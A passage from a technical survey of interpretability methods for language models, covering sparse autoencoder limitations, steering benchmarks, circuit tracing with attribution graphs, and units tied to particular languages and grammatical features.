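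Reconstruction error also affects interventions. If an experimenter replaces an activation with its reconstruction and changes one unit, the output reflects both the change and the reconstruction error. The clamping formula prevents this by adding only the change to the original activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this method, but caution that the model may still never produce the edited activation on ordinary text.

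The formula doesn't help with features that the dictionary missed. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the sparser dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately, and the output remained further from its target even after the experimenters patched many units. Finding no unit for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Interpretable units from a random network

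In 2025, Heap and others tested whether an interpretable dictionary is evidence that the language model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the units automatically. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, average scores were similar to those for trained models.

Random weights don't erase the input, as the probe on an untrained BERT showed. So if a word appears in only some texts, a dictionary trained on the random network's activations can learn a unit that detects it. The unit will be easy to describe, and the description will predict its values well.

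The result is a strong reason not to use average interpretability scores as evidence of what a model has learned. It is a much weaker objection to the clamping experiments, because a random network cannot explain a program, so no steering could make it explain a multiplication as an addition. A dictionary trained on a random network is a useful comparison for any claim based only on when units are active.

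### Other runs find other features

Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Leask and others found that a dictionary's units also depend on its size, with no basic set that stays the same as the dictionary grows. If these units were the model's own features, we would expect different dictionaries to contain the same ones.

The training loss can favour a dictionary unit that combines two of the model's features. Suppose a model represents "this is code" along (1, 0) and "this contains a mistake" along (0, 1). A faulty program activates both at strength 1, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary can rebuild this from two units with values of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the L1 penalty. It can also use a single unit for "mistake in code", with direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41, which adds only 1.41λ. If the dictionary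 has a spare unit and faulty programs are common enough in the data, training will favour the combined unit, even though the model has no separate feature for it.

A larger dictionary has more spare units, so more combinations of features can have their own units. A combined unit may also replace the general one on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. On a faulty program, for example, the "code" unit can stay at 0 because the "faulty code" unit already supplies that part of the activation. An observer who relied on the "code" unit would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to recognise the program as code.

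The unit for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet might be a combination of this kind. It is active on misspellings in code but not in prose, which could mean either that the model computes a feature for errors in code or that the autoencoder combined two features into one unit. Clamping the unit can't easily distinguish these possibilities, since increasing both features at once should also produce code with errors.

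Circular features, such as the days of the week, cause a related difficulty. A dictionary can cover the days with seven units, or with more or fewer, but no number is correct if the feature is two-dimensional. Finding the same unit in several runs wouldn't settle the matter, since two runs could share the bias toward combinations. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that such recurrence doesn't show that the unit's description is right.

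These results are a serious problem for the claim that a dictionary lists the features of a model, but they matter less for a claim about one direction. If an experiment shows that a direction changes the output as its description predicts, that remains true even if another dictionary divides up the activations differently.

### Compared with an ordinary probe

A dictionary might be useful even if its units aren't the model's own features. One way to test this is to compare classifiers trained on unit values with classifiers trained on the original activations. Kantamneni and others did this in 2025 and found no overall advantage for dictionaries.

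Studies with more favourable results sometimes compared the dictionary with a weak alternative. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a classifier that combined the dictionary's unit values and outperformed one that read only the activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and others added a stronger probe that used attention to combine the original activations from all tokens, much of the dictionary's apparent advantage disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues don't treat this as a full explanation of the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their models, data and classifiers.

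Dictionaries are unlikely to do much better than probes. The encoder calculates its values from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. A dictionary could help if labelled examples are scarce, since a classifier with a few meaningful inputs has fewer ways to fit noise. But once researchers know which concept they want and have enough examples of it, a probe is simpler. The case for a dictionary is strongest when nobody has chosen a concept yet, and a comparison of classifiers doesn't test that.

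### AxBench and the reply

Steering is another practical test. Wu and others introduced a benchmark called AxBench in 2025, in which a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept. Another language model scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

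which is 0 if any of the three is 0. One response from later work shows how this operates. When experimenters steered a model with an "alcohol" unit and asked for the French for "good evening", it correctly answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, which makes 1.5. When they steered with a "China" unit and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its total was 0.

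Wu and others concluded that even simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. A language model had written those labels from texts on which the units were active, so a unit could fail simply because it was mislabeled.

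Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", to label units. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a unit was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded tags that had too few posts, as well as units with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then steered the 9B version of Gemma 2 at two layers, using 20 instructions for each match and choosing the steering strength separately for each unit.

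With labels from several of the forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting scored higher overall. Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so the units did introduce their topics. The difference in overall score must therefore come mainly from fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it over prompting in practice.

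The wrong labels were probably only part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested units they had selected under the original labels, and these already steered better than randomly chosen units. Their procedure therefore finds units that are easier to steer with and also labels them better. Their results show that some units in a dictionary control the output well, but not that a typical unit does.

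The procedure also needs labelled text, which a sparse autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary. With labels, a researcher could compute a difference in means directly and skip the autoencoder. The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Llama Scope autoencoder, so the results don't extend to every model. That autoencoder was trained on the base model, which may have contributed to the failure.

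### When a unit fires and what it causes

Another answer from May 2026 concerns labels that are right about when a unit is active but wrong about its effect. This can happen because the encoder weights wᵢ and the direction dᵢ are usually separate lists of numbers. A label based on the unit's most activating texts describes wᵢ, whereas steering adds dᵢ.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a unit in the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B that is most active when the model disclaims human qualities, for instance by saying that it has no feelings. They subtracted the unit's direction, at about a quarter of the typical length of an activation, while the model answered three open-ended questions about its interests. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the unit's label. But the share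 in which the model spoke as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, which would be hard to guess from the label. The text remained as varied as before.

Every steered answer used "we", but most still contained a disclaimer, so subtracting the direction changed the voice more reliably than it removed disclaimers. These percentages come from only 36 answers per setting.

A similar unit in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. Without steering, 87.5% of 96 answers contained disclaimers. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate, as expected, but so did adding it. Adding it at a moderate strength lowered the rate to 34.4%, and the model wrote in a contemplative style instead. However, only 12 of those 96 answers had normal variety and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 units most associated with introspective answers in Qwen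 and found no other clear case. At the strengths that changed the model's style, its text had usually begun to break down, so it's hard to say how common such mismatches are.

Arad and others found in 2025 that few units both activate on texts that clearly share a topic and strongly affect the output. Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests that the two properties occur together more often, because their procedure worked almost as well without the filter for effects on the output. This may be because the units that best match a carefully tagged dataset are unusual.

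A label can also miss an effect that appears only when several units change together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three units in Qwen with nearly perpendicular directions, labelled as philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of them at moderate strength, the model still produced intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at that strength, it often produced the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and quantities.

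When the experimenters suppressed the original three units, a strict test for these codes flagged 7 of 72 responses. It flagged none of 360 when they suppressed five other sets of three units, and 6 of 2,400 when they pushed by a similar amount in random directions. Suppressing the other five sets damaged the text in other ways. Between 8.3% and 54.2% of their responses broke down, compared with 4.2% for the original three, with most of the breakdowns identified by a cruder test for repetition and very short text. Recipes that kept their form but lost their content were specific to the original three units, and nobody would have expected this damage from the units' labels.

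## Circuit tracing: how features combine into an answer

To predict what happens when several units change together, as in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's damaged recipes, we need to know which later features each unit acts on. Circuit tracing tries to find these connections, which we can't see by changing a feature and looking only at the output. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some behaviour. Each connection is a claim that one feature raises or lowers another.

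### Circuits built from dictionary units

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream of every layer, then studied how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers", so they measured this preference as m = log P("are") − log P("is").

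A unit's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the unit takes the value it has on "The teachers". Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every unit, which is too slow for large dictionaries. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which m responds to a tiny change in the unit's value f:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂f) × (new f − old f)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all units at once. The estimate can be inaccurate when m doesn't change linearly with f. Suppose f rises from 0 to 3 and m = ReLU(f − 1), so m stays at 0 until f exceeds 1. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at f = 0 is 0, and so is the estimate. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values of f. In this example, the gradient is 1 at seven of them, so the estimate becomes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In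 Pythia, the single-gradient estimate was accurate for most units but too low in the earliest layers.

They kept the units with large estimated effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way. The part of each activation that the autoencoders failed to rebuild, between 1% and 15% of the variance, could also enter the circuit, as error nodes that nobody can interpret. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

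faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node has its average value. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.6.

Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the behaviour, whereas reproducing half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary units, because an error node counts as one node although it can change in hundreds of dimensions, and the circuits did much worse without the residual stream's error nodes. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's vectors, including the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream.

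They examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the noun nearest the main verb differs in number from the subject. Some units detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause between the subject and its verb, and help carry the subject's number past it. This explanation makes sense, but to get a circuit small enough to read (86 nodes), they had to accept a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the circuit leaves out most of the behaviour.

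### Removing the wrong features from a classifier

A second experiment tested whether people can tell what the units in a circuit do. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The researchers found a circuit of 67 units that influenced its decisions and read the texts that activated each unit. They judged 55 of the units irrelevant to profession and removed them. The table gives accuracy on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

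| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the removal, the classifier's answers barely predicted gender. Nobody used labelled examples of female professors or male nurses to choose the units, so the judgements about what the units represent must have been largely right. This is better evidence for the units than an interpretability score, because units from a random network can sometimes score as well. But it is weak evidence about the connections, since a list of the 67 units would have worked just as well.

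### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

Connections between autoencoder units are hard to calculate exactly because nonlinear feed-forward blocks lie between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by replacing the blocks. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. In their cross-layer version, a unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is

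ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ Σᵢ aᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→ℓ), for all layers k up to ℓ

where aᵢ(k) is the value of unit i in layer k and dᵢ(k→ℓ) is the direction it adds to the output of layer ℓ's block.

They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million units, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, with up to 30 million. When the largest transcoder stood in for all the blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a replacement that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to how the model reached its own. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

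1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the weights with which each position draws on earlier ones.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, but keep the saved attention patterns and the saved scaling factors of the normalisation steps.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original block's.
4. Calculate how much each active unit, input token and error term contributes directly to every later unit and to the output.
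5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. Group similar units by hand and name the groups.
7. Change a group's activity in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output respond as expected.

After the third step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original model, because the error terms make up for any difference. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

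The fourth step is exact because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed. Each contribution is the source unit's value multiplied by a constant weight, and a unit's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. As an invented example, suppose a unit that promotes the word "Austin" becomes active only if its input is at least 2.

| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
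| "Texas" unit | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Name a capital" unit | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.6 |

The total would be 1.1 without the "Texas" unit and 1.8 without the "name a capital" unit, so the "Austin" unit would stay off in either case. In this way, two simple features can produce a third that depends on both.

The resulting map, an attribution graph, can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues give each of a node's inputs a share, with the shares adding up to 1. A path's influence is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the influences of all paths from that node to the output. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

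### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or in one step, from a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

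The attribution graph contains both routes. "Dallas" units activate "Texas" units, and the word "capital" activates units that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" units and the capital-promoting units both contribute to "Austin", directly and through units that promote that word. "Dallas" units also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" units.

Lindsey and colleagues named the groups before they intervened, then pushed each group to a negative multiple of its normal activity.

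| Suppressed group | Groups that weakened | Group that barely changed | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas", "say Austin" | "Say a capital" | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital", "say Austin" | "Texas" | |
| "Say a capital" | | | Words that aren't capitals |

This experiment measures how one feature affects another, which steering experiments usually don't do. The unaffected groups are as important as the weakened ones, because general damage to the model would probably have weakened every group.

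Next they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" units. When they suppressed the "Texas" units in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the capital the model named depended on the state represented in the middle of the computation. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states also worked in some cases but could require a stronger intervention.

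The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer. It doesn't measure how much that route and the shortcut each normally contribute to the answer "Austin", because the experimenters pushed the units outside their usual range.

Some of the agreement between a circuit graph and intervention tests is also automatic. The experimenters hold the changed units fixed up to a chosen layer, so up to that layer the effects on other units must match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the output. Ameisen and colleagues, who describe the procedure, also keep the attention patterns fixed during interventions and usually choose the range of layers with the largest effect. So the tests are better at confirming the general shape of a circuit than the strength of its connections.

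An addition problem from the same project gives a more exact test. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the experimenters suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same logic would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two pathways are clearly separable, but the graph doesn't fully predict what happens when one is suppressed.

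### How much of the computation the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate informally that they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, which also include antonyms in several languages and planned rhymes, come from these successes, and even there the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does. The low success rate is a reason not to treat the Dallas graph as typical.

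One reason for failure is the error terms. In the largest transcoders, reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues measure how this affects a graph with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. For the one unit in the "Austin" example, that share is 2.3/2.6 = 0.88. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be followed all the way from the input tokens to the output. The table compares cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones, which contribute to a single layer. Both scores are for one prompt on the 18-layer model.

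| | Cross-layer | Single-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps from input to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Small losses accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input to every node comes from error terms, 64% of the influence (0.8²) remains after two steps and 41% after four. This roughly explains why the replacement scores differ so much even though completeness is almost the same.

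Shorter paths may be misleading, however. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the single-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" units reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a single step. If the original model does use several layers for this, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

Pruning for readability loses more. These results are for an acronym-completion prompt, with removed nodes counted as errors.

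| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the case studies are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. Even the full graph can be useless on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on those tokens was an error term, so nobody could trace how the model came to refuse.

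A high completeness score would not establish that the connections are right. As a more general check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated units in the original model and compared the effects on later units with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good support for using the graph to generate hypotheses. When they made the same changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A connection between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of connections.

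### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved to a position, but not why the model attended to the source of that information. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't show that an attention head found that word because it follows an earlier "Aunt", since this matching step is part of the frozen attention pattern.

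The same thing happens when the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from a list. According to the graph, it answers "B" because a unit for text after "(B)" is active on the right option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers looked further and found three units that seem to respond to correct options. Interventions confirmed that these units matter, but the researchers could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

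This is a serious gap for the study of truth. A model that checks several statements and picks the true one might do so largely through attention. Its truth features could then be essential to the choice without having a visible connection to it. Later in 2025, Kamath and others began to address this limitation by tracing how features direct attention.

Graphs also omit inactive units by default, although a unit's inactivity can be part of the explanation. For example, Haiku has units that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these units would otherwise have been active. Researchers usually learn this by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name.

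### Repeating and disputing the graphs

The first test of whether such results extend beyond Anthropic's own models used *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The library finds, displays and tests attribution graphs in models with up to 14 billion parameters, provided that transcoders exist for them. Anthropic released it with graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed.

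Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million units. They found a "Texas" group and a "California" group, then multiplied the Texas group by −4 and set the California group to ten times its value on the Oakland prompt.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| "Sacramento" | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
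| "San" | below 3.6% | 11.2% |

General damage to the model can't explain such a specific new answer. "San" begins the names of several Californian cities, so the swap may have moved the model towards California as well as its capital. These pushes are very large, and Hanna and colleagues don't report how the model responds to smaller ones.

A harder test is a task whose mechanism researchers have already worked out by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found neurons that promote years after the starting year, suppress earlier ones, and adjust when the starting year changes. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports the results of using a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 units on the same task.

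Many of its units were relevant and easy to interpret. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" was active before later dates in lists, even a date in Roman numerals. But it promoted high numbers whatever the starting year was, so it supported 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another unit worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire therefore broke the behaviour into different parts from those in the earlier study. This may be partly because the units were chosen using a single prompt, with the year 1711. The transcoder may also have split one general comparison into many narrow rules, much as a large dictionary splits broad features into specific ones.

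Ameisen and colleagues saw similar splitting in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all twelve. This makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, because the same step may involve different units in each. Mueller and colleagues list generality, the range of inputs an explanation covers, as a criterion for a good causal explanation and note that few studies measure it. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of a task.

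Scores for circuits also depend on how researchers calculate them. Ameisen and colleagues cite a finding by Miller and others that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can greatly alter a circuit's faithfulness. In 2025, Mueller and others released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make methods easier to compare on common tasks and metrics. One part scores how well a small circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, and the other scores how well a method locates a given intermediate variable. In the second part, sparse autoencoder units did no better than single coordinates of the activations, while distributed alignment search did best. The result concerns autoencoders, so it doesn't directly test transcoder graphs.

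Small circuits may not require learned units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes this position in its title, whereas Marks and colleagues had found that circuits of neurons have to be much larger. The two claims can both be true if the newer one concerns neurons in the strict sense, inside the feed-forward blocks, because Marks and colleagues used coordinates of the model's other vectors. Circuits of real neurons would need no error terms and wouldn't depend on a replacement that might work differently from the model. However, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the neurons of the 18-layer model, counting only strongly active neurons, and found that the transcoders did substantially better on both interpretability and reconstruction.

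## Features for languages and grammar

Researchers have studied language with both neurons and dictionary units, so it is a good case for comparing the two. A sentence's language, grammar and meaning are easy to confuse. For example, "Les chats dormaient" is in French, has a plural subject and a past-tense verb, and means "The cats were sleeping". If a model represents these three properties separately, an experimenter should be able to switch the output to German while keeping the subject plural, or make the subject singular without changing the language.

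### Neurons that respond to one language

In 2023, Gurnee and others found a neuron in the Pythia models that is active on French text. Disabling it made the model's predictions worse on French but had little effect elsewhere.

In 2024, Kojima and others trained classifiers on neuron activations to find neurons that distinguish one language from the rest. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), those neurons lie mostly in the early and late layers, and changing fewer than 1% of a model's neurons can substantially alter the language it writes in.

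Tang and others measured how often each neuron is active in each language. They divided these rates by their sum to get shares pₖ and calculated the entropy

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

A neuron active on 30% of French tokens but 1% each of English and Spanish tokens has shares of 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, which give an entropy of 0.28. If it were equally active in all three languages, its entropy would be ln 3, or 1.10. Switching off a small set of low-entropy neurons mainly damaged the model's abilities in one language.

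Such neurons seem to affect which language the model handles more than how well it handles that language. The survey also describes a study in which manipulating them did not reliably improve results on two benchmarks for languages with little training data.

### A few dictionary units per language

Because single neurons are so often polysemantic, later studies looked for languages among the units of sparse autoencoders. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 100 sentences through three models in each of ten languages. The sentences were translations of one another, so the texts differed mainly in language. For each unit and language, they calculated

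ν = (average value in that language) − (average value across the other nine)

If a unit averages 20 on Chinese text and 1 across the other languages, its score for Chinese is 19. For most languages, one unit scored far above the rest, and for some, a second unit also scored high.

A unit with a high score for one language can also be active in others. A unit that averages 30 in French and 10 elsewhere scores higher than one that averages 15 in French and 0 elsewhere. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French unit was also one of the top two for Spanish.

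Wong and colleagues' method, LangFIR, needs text only in the target language. They keep the units that are active in every one of 100 sentences, then discard those also active in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. Random tokens don't form text in any language, so the discarded units probably respond to something general, such as punctuation. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this filter removed nearly all candidates and usually left fewer than five units per language. Without the filter, steering produced the target language about 18 times less often.

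In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted Tang's entropy measure to dictionary units in all layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A unit had to be active on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. Of about two million units, 540 qualified for one of 15 languages, an average of 36 per language, or about two per layer. Three different selection rules thus all give a handful of units per language and layer, which is good evidence that the models represent language identity compactly.

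A small test by Deng and colleagues suggests that a unit for Spanish tracks the language of the surrounding text as well as detecting Spanish words. The test used sentences that switch language at the final noun, with only five sentences per language. When a Korean noun followed a Spanish beginning, the Spanish unit was more active on the noun than when the noun stood alone, and the Korean unit was less active.

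The written descriptions of some units are harder to interpret. Andrylie and colleagues report Korean units described as responding to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Japanese unit that activates strongly on parts of Bulgarian words. The descriptions reflect only each unit's strongest activations, but they suggest that a unit can pass a test for one language and also respond to something else.

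### Removing a language

Deng and colleagues tested whether a model uses these units by removing the directions of the top two units for a language, one layer at a time, and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose much more in the target language than in the others. In some layers, removing both French units together raised the loss on French far more than the two separate removals combined, perhaps because each unit can partly compensate when the other is missing. The loss on Japanese hardly changed, but the loss on Spanish did rise in some layers, as we would expect where French and Spanish share a unit.

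Wong and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with their own units. The damage was again largely confined to the target language and was generally greater in later layers.

English was the exception, because removing its units had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with the model's general concepts and so has few units of its own. The filter may also have discarded real English units, because a model's vocabulary contains many English words and random tokens may activate those units. This can't be the whole explanation, since Andrylie and colleagues also got unusual results for English without using random tokens.

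Only Andrylie and colleagues compared dictionary units directly with neurons. They suppressed all of a language's units in every layer at once, then did the same with neurons chosen by Tang's method. Suppressing the units damaged the target language more and affected other languages less. Counting active units also identified the language of a text almost as well as fastText, a standard language classifier, while counting neurons did poorly. But on the larger Gemma 2 models, both methods came close to fastText overall, so the dictionary's advantage may depend on the model.

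### Switching the output language

A stricter test is to make the model write in another language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one dictionary unit in one layer of Gemma 2 9B while the model continued English prompts. They raised the unit by the difference between its average values on target-language and English sentences, so the change was roughly natural in size, unlike the clamping of the Golden Gate Bridge unit.

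| Target language | Outputs in that language after steering | Instruction-trained model asked for that language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% |

One direction is often enough to switch the output language. Steering worked best in the middle to late layers, around layers 29 to 36 of 42 for Spanish and French, and did little in early ones. The success rates are probably slightly too high, because Chou and colleagues tried three units in each layer and reported the best result on the same prompts. The steered text seemed to stay on topic. Its similarity to the English prompt was between 0.40 and 0.51, while two ordinary English continuations had a similarity of 0.46 to each other.

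These results don't show that finding the direction requires a dictionary, since a difference in means also gives a single direction. Wong and colleagues compared this method with their units on translation from English. They prompted the model for a translation without naming the target language, so the steering had to determine the language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

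| Model | Difference in means | Wong and colleagues' units | Language named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.9 | 26.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 23.4 | 34.7 |

The dictionary units were only slightly better than the difference in means, and naming the language in the prompt was much better than either. When the model had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, naming the language did worst, because the model kept answering in English. The units again averaged slightly higher than the difference in means (19.4 against 18.9).

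Deng and colleagues instead steered with a difference-in-means vector, which they added only at tokens where their units for the original language were active. With this restriction they could steer three layers at once, and success averaged over nine languages was 89.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84.1% for ordinary steering at one layer. On Gemma 2 2B there was no gain (88.5% against 88.9%). The experiment shows that the units are useful for deciding where to steer, but it provides little evidence about whether their own directions control the language.

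None of these three studies used language-specific neurons as a steering baseline. Andrylie and colleagues steered with many units in all layers and found that stronger steering produced the target language more often but also led to more incoherent text.

### Grammatical properties

To find features for grammar, researchers need texts that differ in one property and very little else. For *LinguaLens* (2025), Jing, Yao and colleagues built 50 pairs of sentences for each of 145 linguistic features in English and Chinese, ranging from past tense to metaphor. In a pair for the passive voice, for example, one sentence might contain "is eaten" and the other "eats".

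Each dictionary unit in Llama-3.1-8B received two scores, both conditional probabilities computed over pairs of inputs with and without a property. Sufficiency is how often adding the property switches the unit on, among pairs where the unit was off without it. Necessity is how often removing the property switches the unit off, among pairs where the unit was on with it. The units selected for English word forms averaged 0.73 for sufficiency and 0.80 for necessity. Like probe accuracy, these scores show only that a unit detects the property.

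To test whether the model uses the selected units, Jing and colleagues set them to 10 or 0 while the model wrote, and had GPT-4o judge whether the associated property became more or less prominent. They made the same changes to random units as a control.

| Property | More prominent at 10: selected units | Random units | Less prominent at 0: selected units | Random units | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
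| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% | 46.9 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two effects, each corrected for the random control. For politeness, the corrected gain is (60 − 32)/(100 − 32) = 0.41 and the corrected reduction is (44 − 20)/44 = 0.55, so the combined score is 0.47.

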